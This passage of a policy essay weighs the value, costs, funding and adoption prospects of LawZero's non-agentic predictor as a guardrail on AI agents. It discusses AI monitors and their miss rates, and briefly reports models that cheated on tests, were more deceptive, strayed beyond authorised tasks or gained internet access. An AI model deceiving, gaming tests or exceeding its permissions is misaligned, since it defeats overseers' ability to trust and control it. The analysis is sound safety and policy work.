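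The benefit of using a predictor as a guardrail is hard to separate from the risk that it makes agents stronger, because a guardrail needs to be roughly as capable as the agent it checks. A predictor too weak to improve an agent would probably also be too weak to assess what a strong agent was doing. So it would be inconsistent to assume a very capable predictor when estimating the benefit and a mediocre one when estimating the risk.

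One reason to expect the benefit to be larger is that an agent choosing between the courier and waiting only needs to tell an 80% chance from a 40% chance, while a guardrail needs to tell a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk. Research that mainly improved estimates of rare harms would therefore help guardrails much more than it helped agents reach their goals, but better general knowledge of the world would help both.

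Much also depends on whether other developers keep the safety features. If they copied the whole design, including the limits on harm and the ban on training for consequences, the research could make agents safer as well as stronger. If they took only the contextualised data and then used reinforcement learning as usual, most of the safety argument would no longer apply. Companies have a reason to keep some safety features, since an agent that deletes its owner's files costs the owner money, but they have less reason to keep features that mainly protect other people.

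The forum post *llms as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as planning tools are an "accelerant" for dangerous agents that arrive later. It suggests it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down the tools, so that agents arrive before the tools become too powerful. This made more sense before capable agents existed. Developers now put new models into agents almost immediately, so improvements in planning have little time to build up unused. Agents could still improve suddenly if LawZero spent years developing a much better predictor in private and someone then stole it and used it in an agent.

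A commenter in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* replies that conversion is hardly an argument against this line of research, because all alignment research carries the same kind of risk. Methods for building well-behaved agents could probably also be used to build badly behaved ones. That is a good reason not to reject the research outright, but the size of the risk varies between projects. For example, a better test for deception would probably add less to agents' abilities than a better model of the world would, and someone choosing between the two should take that into account.

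### Whether guardrails encourage riskier use

The research could also do harm without making any agent more capable. If companies trust a guardrail, they may give agents more work, more access and less supervision. If a guardrail stops 90% of harmful actions, a company that ran ten times as many agents would let through as many harmful actions as it did before it had the guardrail. The harm would be greater than before if the company also gave the agents more dangerous jobs.

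Economists have studied this effect in cars since Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which concluded that American safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died, offsetting the gain, and Peltzman attributed this to riskier driving. Later evidence is mixed. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through technical measures?* (1994) found that Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without. Observers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less well. But Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that seat belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign of riskier driving.

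One possible explanation is that drivers can feel when their brakes are better and make use of them, while a seat belt does nothing until a crash. A guardrail on an AI agent seems more like the brakes, because companies would install it partly so that their agents could do more.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. This adds some evidence for Gwern's warning that people check a tool less as they come to trust it. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving every step to watching for trouble.

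Anthropic later offered a mode in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. According to *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users had been approving 93% of requests, and the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users wanted. The classifier was an improvement for people who had already turned off approval requests, but it could be worse for someone who used to read every request carefully.

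Safety tools can also affect whether a company releases a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. Its policy allowed the release of such a model only with stricter protections, which included classifiers. Releasing it may have been a good decision, but we can't measure the classifiers' benefit by comparing Claude Opus 4 with and without them, because Anthropic might not have released the model without them.

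The usual reply is that companies would have used agents without guardrails anyway. Suppose 100 companies would let agents make payments with or without a guardrail, and without one each loses $1 million a year through harmful actions. A guardrail that stopped 90% of these losses would save them $90 million a year. If it also led another 200, more cautious companies to use agents, they would lose $100,000 each, or $20 million in total. Losses would still fall by $70 million, and the cautious companies would get the benefits of using agents.

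The result changes if the guardrail is much worse than people believe. If it stopped only 40% of the losses, the first 100 companies would save $40 million, but the 200 newcomers would lose $120 million, so total losses would rise by $80 million. Confidence in the guardrail is therefore more dangerous when it is mistaken, and a company might not discover its mistake for years if the harms were rare.

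The reply is convincing for coding and office work, where agents are already common and many people run them with few checks. It is less convincing for uses that companies still avoid because the risks are too high, such as letting an agent run a power grid without an operator. A trusted guardrail could persuade a company to go ahead with such a use, and if the guardrail failed, much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

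## Whether it would be ready in time and used without a legal requirement

A guardrail can't reduce harm, or lead people to use agents in riskier ways, until someone finishes it and companies install it. LawZero has far less money than the companies that build agents, and nothing requires those companies to use what LawZero makes.

### LawZero's money, staff and plan

LawZero started in June 2025 with nearly US$30 million from philanthropists (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*). In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Bengio put the total at about US$35 million and expected governments to add hundreds of millions. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to CAN$300 million, a little over US$200 million. The Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* (TVN24)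 puts Canada's share at CAN$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

It had about 40 staff in July. It hopes to have 100 within a year and well over 300 later (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*).

The short-term plan is to adapt existing models into a guardrail, and the long-term plan is to train a predictor from scratch. Bengio wants the programme to have something usable whenever time runs out, and stronger guarantees if there is more time. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says that LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

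Before that, LawZero has to show that the method works. Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. One trains small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compares each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The other further trains a larger existing model, preferably one that hasn't been through reinforcement learning, and tracks whether deception falls as training continues and whether ability falls too.

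The mathematical guarantee applies only to a model trained from scratch. Training a full-size one would cost billions of dollars that LawZero doesn't have, so the version it can afford at a useful size is adapted from an existing model and has no guarantee. Bengio thinks this version will probably be fine anyway, and companies may care more about measured results than about a guarantee.

The results could be hard to interpret. LawZero has found that most open-weight models, which anyone can download, score worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. A fall in scores could therefore be mistaken for an effect of making the model honest. LawZero could check by giving a second copy the same amount of ordinary training and comparing the two. Using small models is also a problem because, if hidden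 goals appear mainly in large networks, a good result at 10 billion parameters is weak evidence about a network 100 times the size.

### How this compares with the leading developers

Booth pointed out that even ten times LawZero's original funding would look small beside the roughly $200 billion that tech giants spent on AI in 2024. The new Canadian and German money is also small by comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That means costs of about $21 billion in three months, or roughly $230 million a day, so the two countries' whole commitment would cover OpenAI's costs for about a day.

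This comparison is somewhat unfair to LawZero because OpenAI's costs include serving its many customers. Bengio also says that Scientist AI can use the same kinds of network and nearly the same training techniques as ordinary models, so other companies' improvements, for example in memory, should carry over. LawZero mainly has to work out a different training objective and a different way of preparing data. But someone still has to pay for the computing to train at full size. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics worry the leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

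AI developers expect much stronger AI soon. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" arrives before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Minimal AGI is the weakest system Legg would count as artificial general intelligence. Outside forecasters have given much later dates, though for a harder milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century.

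If LawZero had a convincing prototype at the end of 2027, then took a year to raise the billions it needs and another year to train the full predictor, it would finish at the end of 2029. That is nearly two years after OpenAI's target date but 20 years before the date the median expert predicts.

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of harm. If agents regularly delete files and leak passwords, each year of delay loses a year of benefit, but the guardrail is still worth having in 2030. If the main danger is that companies will trust deceptive agents to design their successors in 2028, a predictor finished in 2029 would be too late. Bengio is especially worried about this second danger, and hopes that a rough guardrail would allow time for the more ambitious work. This order is sensible, but the rough guardrail, which is the part most likely to be ready in time, also has the weakest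 theory behind it.

### Which uses could start with a smaller predictor

The four uses differ a lot in how large the predictor must be and how much a delay would hurt.

- Forming part of safer agents. This needs a predictor about as large as the best existing models, because customers would compare the result with the best existing agents. Bengio says that LawZero couldn't do it alone, and that companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay.
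- Checking agents' actions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that it must be at least as smart as the agent. Both could be true if a smaller system can learn as much about harm as the agent knows. That is easier to believe about deleting files than about flaws in 2,000 lines of code.
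- Alignment research. LawZero can develop better calibration methods on small models and give them to everyone. Forecasting whether a new training method will make an agent deceptive probably takes a much larger predictor, and it has the tightest deadline.
- Science. A predictor for one field can be small, and a hospital will still want to know which drug to test in 2032. The added value could shrink in the meantime, because ordinary models and narrow predictors will keep improving.

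How well a guardrail keeps up with new agents depends largely on which model LawZero adapts. LawZero needs access to the model's weights, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A guardrail built on an open-weight model could probably keep up with agents that run on similar models. This would be quite useful, because models from several open-weight developers had high cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. To keep up with the newest agents from OpenAI or Anthropic, LawZero would probably need one of the leading developers to share a model. Patriquin reports that LawZero has so far talked about working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer.

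LawZero would also have to repeat some of this work whenever a better base model came out. It could reuse the contextualised data, but would need to redo the further training and check the calibration each time.

### What a company would pay for a guardrail

Wiblin suggested that training a predictor as capable as the agent, as well as the agent itself, would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio broadly agreed. Several companies could share the cost of training one predictor, but each would still have to pay to run it.

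Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on computing for its agents. Having a predictor of the same size read everything they did could add up to another $1 million. A classifier with an overhead of 1%, which is about what Anthropic's newest weapons filters seem to have, would add $10,000. The company could run the classifier on everything and send only the most suspicious 5% to the predictor, for about $60,000 in total. But the predictor would never check a harmful action that the classifier had wrongly cleared.

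The predictor would also slow the agent down. If it took ten seconds to consider each action, a 500-step task would take an extra 83 minutes. That hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, but it would be too slow for an agent that talks to customers. The company could use the predictor's fast mode for routine steps and save the slower mode, which generates chains of intermediate statements, for steps that can't be undone. False alarms would also block some useful work.

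The easiest customers to win should be companies that already use a full-size language model as a monitor, since they could switch to a predictor of similar size for little extra money. But Wiblin understood from Anthropic's documents in April that the company had tried other models as monitors for its Mythos model and settled on Mythos itself because it was smarter. He thought this contradictory, since a company that doesn't trust a model has little reason to trust that model to monitor itself, and he saw some value in an independent judge even if it was much less intelligent. If his account is right, at least one leading developer put ability ahead of independence, which is discouraging for LawZero because it is likely to be behind on ability for years.

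### What it would get in return

The most obvious benefit to a company is fewer accidents, but the company doesn't pay for all the accidents its agents cause. Suppose that, without any monitoring, a company's agents would do $1 million of damage a year to the company and $3 million to other people, and that its existing monitor prevents 70% of both. A predictor that prevented half of the remaining damage would save the company $150,000 a year and other people $450,000. If the predictor cost the company $500,000 a year in computing, delays and false alarms, it would be worth having overall, but the company would lose $350,000 a year.

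Courts could change this by making companies pay for the harm. In this example, the predictor would be worth buying only if the company were liable for more than three quarters of the damage to others. Liability works worst for the biggest disasters, because a company with $10 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage.

Insurance might lead companies to use a guardrail without a legal requirement. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI. A company that can't insure its agents has to bear the losses itself, which gives it more reason to prevent them. Insurers might eventually cover only companies with an approved guardrail, which would work rather like private regulation. But Patriquin names no insurers and gives no figures, and insurers' reluctance to cover AI doesn't show that a guardrail would satisfy them. Insurers usually want a record of past losses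 before they lower premiums. LawZero's guardrail will start without one, while developers are already building one for their own monitors.

Customers' trust is the third possible benefit. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that the trust gap in AI is widening. Forde compared AI with bridges, which people cross without a thought because an engineer has signed the drawings, inspectors check the structure and a bad calculation can end a career. The comparison is good, but it mostly supports having rules, because bridge builders don't choose whether to be inspected. A nonprofit's guardrail would give AI inspectors a better tool, but it wouldn't provide the inspectors.

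Patriquin cites a forecast that the market for products that manage AI trust, risk and security will reach US$21 billion a year by 2035. That category is much broader than guardrails for agents, so the forecast is very weak evidence that anyone will buy a guardrail built on non-agentic AI.

### Why the leading companies might not bother

Bengio attributes companies' risk-taking to competition. A company that held back a dangerous model while its rivals carried on would fall behind, so taking the risk can be rational for each company even though it is bad for everyone. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that the leading companies could easily afford to test Scientist AI, but their staff are absorbed in small improvements to the methods they already use.

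Wiblin thought a company losing the race might be more willing to gamble on a different method because it has less to lose. A leader that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI could lose its position if the method failed. Bengio found the argument plausible, but neither could name a company likely to try it.

Bengio also believes that Scientist AI could be more capable than ordinary models because its reasoning is better structured. If so, companies would want it for selfish reasons. Wiblin replied that companies would already be investing in it if that were true. Part of Bengio's answer in April was that companies didn't understand the proposal because the mathematics wasn't public. LawZero published the mathematics in July, so this answer will become less convincing if companies continue to show little interest.

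An add-on guardrail avoids some of these obstacles. A company can install it without changing how it trains its agents, try it on one product and remove it if it causes problems. Bengio gives this as a reason for building the guardrail first, and it is probably the best reason to expect at least some companies to use LawZero's work voluntarily.

### What OpenAI did without being forced

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence that competition does not always prevent AI companies from taking voluntary safety measures. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company has also introduced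 safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

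So a leading company will sometimes make real sacrifices for safety when no law requires it. The pause in September lasted 11 days, or about 3% of a year. If OpenAI would accept that much delay, it might also accept a guardrail that slowed its work by a similar amount. OpenAI also withstood the pause. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and is still one of the leaders.

This is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would buy a guardrail from anyone else. It responded to its failures by expanding its own monitoring, tightening its own containment and writing its own rules. It gave outside researchers deep access to its monitoring system for three weeks, which shows some willingness to hear independent criticism, but a temporary review is easier to accept than another organisation's software running during every task. An outside guardrail would also need access to a lot of confidential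 work. LawZero could keep that work private by letting OpenAI run the predictor on OpenAI's computers, but OpenAI would then hold the weights, which could be used to build stronger agents.

Safety cases might give developers a reason to adopt a guardrail voluntarily. Anyone writing a safety case needs evidence about how often harmful actions get past the checks. A guardrail's detection rate, measured on thousands of realistic actions, would be useful evidence, especially if the guardrail made different mistakes from OpenAI's monitors. The safety theorem would help less, because the reviewer would ask for the values of C and R and nobody could supply them.

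All of this was also voluntary. OpenAI decided when the pauses ended and can rewrite its standards for releasing models. Its choices are weak evidence of what a smaller company with thin profits, or someone running a downloaded agent at home, would do.

### If monitoring is compulsory but agents are legal

Governments could require companies to monitor their agents without restricting the agents themselves. Booth reports that Bengio sees a need for regulation to ensure companies adopt safe practices, however good the technology is. Several existing laws partly meet that need.

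The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and phases them in over several years. Providers must design these systems to keep logs automatically and to let people oversee and interrupt them. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and keep the logs for at least six months. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

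California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act (2025) requires reports within 72 hours.

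A non-agentic monitor could help a company meet all these rules. It could alert the person responsible for oversight, show the intermediate statements behind its estimate and record each decision. It wouldn't satisfy the European rules by itself, because they require people who can understand and stop the system. More importantly for LawZero, none of these laws requires a particular kind of monitor, so a company that only wanted to comply would choose the cheapest. An ordinary language model would be enough, and a fairly crude classifier might be too.

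A differently worded law could change this. If it required monitors to catch 95% of the harmful actions in an official test while interrupting very little harmless work, companies would pay for accuracy, and LawZero would do well if its predictor was the most accurate. If it required the monitor and the agent to come from different developers, companies could comply by using Claude to check GPT, or the reverse. A rule against monitors trained by reinforcement learning would favour LawZero most, but to justify it regulators would need good evidence that such monitors were worse, which doesn't exist yet.

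The research could make better laws more likely. Bengio argues that governments hesitate to regulate partly because they fear safety rules would hold back their own companies. A guardrail that caught far more harm than existing monitors, at a tolerable cost, would reduce that fear and give lawmakers a realistic standard to put into law.

The governments of Canada and Germany could also put LawZero's guardrail on agents in their own ministries without passing a law about anyone else's agents. Their ministers presented the funding partly as a way to strengthen technological sovereignty, so both governments have a reason to use the guardrail even if an American company's monitor is slightly better. This looks like one of the more likely routes to early adoption, and it would give the guardrail the track record that insurers and private companies would want.

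### If nobody buys it

Rivals might become so safe that LawZero's product is only 10% better and nobody wants it. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, told Patriquin that in that case "we've won" and there would still be champagne in the office.

This is the right attitude for a nonprofit whose aim is safe AI, and it makes LawZero less likely than an ordinary company to exaggerate its competitors' faults. But it doesn't settle what the research is worth. If OpenAI and Anthropic would have made their agents safe anyway, the outcome is good for the world, but LawZero's CAN$300 million has added very little to it. LawZero could claim some of the credit if developers had copied its methods, or had improved their own monitors because a better one was about to appear. Otherwise the money would have been like an insurance premium on a house that never burned down, which can be reasonable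 to pay, but only if the risk was high enough at the time.

Sales could also be poor because most of the harm the guardrail prevents falls on people other than the companies that would buy it, or because those companies wrongly believe their agents are already safe. To tell which explanation is right, LawZero would need to know how often agents that run without its guardrail still cause serious harm.

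## How much of the total value depends on restriction

A restriction on agents could rescue research that companies had ignored, so anyone deciding whether to fund non-agentic AI needs to know how much of its value rests on that possibility. Let p be the chance of restriction, R the value of the research if restriction comes, and U its value if restriction never comes. The total expected value is

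V = pR + (1 − p)U = U + p(R − U).

On the right-hand side, U is the baseline value of the research in every future, and restricted futures add R − U.

### Two measures of dependence

Suppose U is $100 million, R is $300 million and p is 10%. The total value is $120 million, with $30 million from restricted futures and $90 million from unrestricted ones. Restricted futures account for 25% of the total, but if restriction became impossible, the total would fall by only 17%, to $100 million.

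People can easily confuse these two measures:

- Share earned in restricted futures = pR / V.
- Share that would vanish if restriction were impossible = p(R − U) / V.

Whenever U is positive, the share of value earned in restricted futures is larger than the share that depends on restriction, because the research would still be worth U in those futures if agents weren't restricted. If R equals U, 10% of the value is earned in restricted futures, but none of it depends on restriction. The gap narrows as R grows. If R is $2 billion, twenty times U, the total is $290 million, of which 69% is earned in restricted futures and 66% would be lost if agents were never restricted.

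Restricted futures earn more than half of the value when pR is greater than (1 − p)U, which means when

R/U > (1 − p)/p.

R must be more than 19 times U if the chance of restriction is 5%, nine times U if it is 10%, and three times U if it is 25%. The share that would vanish exceeds one half at a slightly higher ratio, when R/U is above (1 + p)/p, which is 11 at a 10% chance.

Neither share makes much sense if U is negative, which could happen if the research strengthened agents more than it helped people control them. The research could then be worth doing only because agents might be restricted. For example, with U at −$100 million and R at $2 billion, the total is $110 million, and making restriction impossible would reduce it by 191%.

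### Three illustrative cases

U is the sum of four uses, minus the costs. The value of each use is

chance it is ready in time × chance people use it × added value × stakes.

The stakes are the money at issue, such as the losses agents would cause despite existing monitors. The added value is the fraction of the stakes that the predictor would save or gain beyond what the best substitute would. The costs are the harm from making agents stronger and from encouraging riskier use. They exclude the research budget, which is easier to handle by asking what else it could fund.

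The figures below are invented, in billions of US dollars, and only illustrate the calculation. The sceptic thinks LawZero's predictor will probably be late and barely better than ordinary models. The proponent expects it to work, sell and catch a lot that other monitors miss.

| If restriction never comes | Sceptic | Middle | Proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking agents | 20% × 10% × 2% × 400 = 0.16 | 50% × 20% × 5% × 400 = 2 | 70% × 50% × 20% × 400 = 28 |
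| Alignment research | 10% × 10% × 1% × 500 = 0.05 | 30% × 30% × 2% × 500 = 0.9 | 60% × 50% × 5% × 500 = 7.5 |
| Science | 20% × 10% × 0.1% × 1,000 = 0.02 | 50% × 20% × 0.5% × 1,000 = 0.5 | 70% × 50% × 2% × 1,000 = 7 |
| Safer agents | 2% × 5% × 5% × 600 = 0.03 | 10% × 10% × 10% × 600 = 0.6 | 30% × 25% × 20% × 600 = 9 |
| Costs | −0.16 | −1 | −11.5 |
| U | 0.1 | 3 | 40 |

The proponent's costs are the highest because a predictor good enough to check strong agents would also be good enough to improve them.

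Adding the uses together overstates U a little, because a guardrail would get credit for stopping some harmful actions that a safer agent would never take. The uses would also tend to succeed or fail together, because they all need an honest and accurate predictor. This makes it more likely that all four fail than if they were separate projects, though it doesn't change the average.

Restriction changes most of the inputs to the estimate of total value. The value of non-agentic AI for science rises the most, because scientists can no longer use agents instead. Its value for alignment research rises for a similar reason, and also because researchers have more time. Restriction also leaves fewer agents to check, and the law bars safer agents along with the rest.

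| If restriction comes | Sceptic | Middle | Proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking agents | 20% × 10% × 2% × 100 = 0.04 | 50% × 20% × 5% × 100 = 0.5 | 70% × 50% × 20% × 100 = 7 |
| Alignment research | 20% × 20% × 2% × 500 = 0.4 | 50% × 50% × 4% × 500 = 5 | 80% × 70% × 10% × 500 = 28 |
| Science | 20% × 40% × 2% × 1,000 = 1.6 | 50% × 60% × 5% × 1,000 = 15 | 70% × 80% × 10% × 1,000 = 56 |
| Safer agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
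| Costs | −0.04 | −0.5 | −1 |
| R | 2 | 20 | 90 |

The three people also disagree about the chance of restriction, which gives these results:

| | Sceptic | Middle | Proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of restriction (p) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Total value | 0.195 | 4.7 | 50 |
| Share earned in restricted futures | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| Share that would vanish | 49% | 36% | 20% |

The proponent thinks restriction is four times as likely as the sceptic does, but a smaller share of the proponent's total value depends on it. This is because R is 2.25 times U for the proponent and 20 times U for the sceptic. Someone who doubts that the predictor can compete with agents and ordinary monitors will value it mainly as a backup in case they become unavailable.

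### Which input matters most

Starting from the middle case, the next table changes one input at a time from the sceptic's figure to the proponent's.

| Input changed | Total value | Share that would vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail's added value, 2% to 20% | 3.6 to 10.3 | 50% to 12% |
| Chance of restriction, 5% to 20% | 3.9 to 6.4 | 22% to 53% |
| Added value in science under restriction, 2% to 10% | 3.8 to 6.2 | 21% to 52% |
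| Chance that companies use the guardrail, 10% to 50% | 3.8 to 7.5 | 47% to 20% |
| Chance that the guardrail is ready in time, 20% to 70% | 3.6 to 5.4 | 50% to 30% |

The guardrail's added value has the largest effect on both results, partly because the proponent's figure is ten times the sceptic's. A range this wide seems right, since nobody has compared a Scientist AI predictor with the monitors that companies already use. A good experiment on guardrails would probably be even more useful than a better forecast of what governments will do.

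Doubling all the stakes and costs would double the total without changing either share. Raising only the stakes of agents' mistakes would change the shares a lot, and those stakes could be enormous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100.

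That catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so a 10% chance of it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the research reduced the risk by a thousandth of its size, it would save 80,000 lives on average. At $1 million a life, this would be worth $80 billion, far more than everything in the middle case combined. But nobody can tell whether the research would reduce the risk by a thousandth, by a millionth or not at all.

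### Why a guardrail may be worth more without restriction

In the middle case, checking agents is worth $2 billion if restriction never comes and $0.5 billion if it does, because restriction removes most of the agents that need checking. A project that built only this guardrail would be worth about 8% more if restriction were impossible, so the share of its value that would vanish is about −8%.

A ban on dangerous agents may be very good news for people who fund non-agentic AI mainly out of fear of agents, even though it would reduce the need for non-agentic AI as a guardrail.

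A restriction that licensed some agents could reverse this. Suppose a quarter of the stakes remained, as in the table, but the law required a strong guardrail on every licensed agent. If the chance of companies using LawZero's version rose from 20% to more than 80%, the guardrail would be worth more under restriction, even with fewer agents to check. But the licensing rules would have to favour LawZero's version over an ordinary model.

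### How likely is restriction?

Forecasts have deadlines that the definition of restriction does not. In early June 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus showed a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030. If the yearly chance stayed the same, the chance of such a treaty by the end of 2050 would be about 30%.

A late restriction matters much less. If it came after the research had done 80% of its useful work in unrestricted conditions, R in the middle case would be about $6.4 billion instead of $20 billion. So p is best read here as the chance of a restriction within roughly the next ten years.

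Other forecasts range widely, mostly because they are about different events:

- Metaculus had a 9% estimate, also in early June, that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. It also had a 40% estimate of US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050.
- Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% for an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033. This is close to the definition of restriction used here, but it was a small market that traded in play money.
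- An August 2025 page on Metaculus gave a 26% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development before 2030, and 40% before 2035.
- The median expert and superforecaster surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

A treaty that only monitored AI would leave people free to use agents, which probably explains much of the difference between 26% and 5%. Blocking the release of one system is also a much weaker step than restricting agents in general. The US government came close to blocking a release in June, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after their release, but Americans could still use both models.

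Most of these forecasts also predate the events of the autumn, which began in September when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it in January.

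Democrats will control both houses by then, so the bill should at least get more attention. But President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree about licensing and liability. It predicts hearings first, then real momentum for safety standards, independent audits and mandatory incident reporting.

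Trump's own position is slightly unclear because news organisations transcribed his 19 November speech differently. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him opposing any form of "robust regulation", while Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would leave more room for American laws. Both versions rule out a strong treaty, and in both Trump opposes anything that would "control" or "stifle" the technology. He therefore looks unlikely to sign a restriction unless something changes his mind.

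Other proposals in Washington would probably do more for U than for p. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable for certain kinds of harm their AI causes, giving them more reason to pay for a good guardrail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on 30 November that would let the government block unsafe models and might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies used a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Under a law like this, companies would develop agents more slowly, but people would keep using them.

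China's leaders are more open to regulation in principle. President Xi Jinping called this summer for more laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. China could adopt all of these and still have widespread agents, and the fact that Xi wants control doesn't mean China would accept limits that left it behind the United States.

In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold a dialogue by November. Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The agreement covers only military decisions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy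 would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A disaster could quickly change the prospects for US-China cooperation. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University says in Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis". In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the AI security company Gladstone AI, consider a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, but expect that an AI accident with a large death toll would bring Trump and Xi together directly. Even then, they say, nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped.

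The survey by the Forecasting Research Institute implies about a 31% chance of a major AI-caused harm event by 2035. If one such event in four led to restriction, the chance of restriction through this route alone would be roughly 8%. One in four may be too high, since an event that killed 50 people would count as major, while the Harrises have in mind something like a month-long power cut that kills two million.

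A probability of about 10% that AI agents will be restricted in the next decade seems reasonable, and anything from 5% to 20% is easy to defend. At 10%, futures with restriction account for most of the research's expected value only if R is more than nine times U.

### Would the law allow the predictor?

Another weakness of R is that a law written to stop dangerous agents might also stop Scientist AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence mainly by ability. Its definition includes any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It doesn't require the system to have goals or take actions.

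Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, a general predictor that could assess drugs, plans and computer code as well as an expert might also fall under the ban. Its lack of goals might do little to exempt it, since a fairly short program can turn it into an agent.

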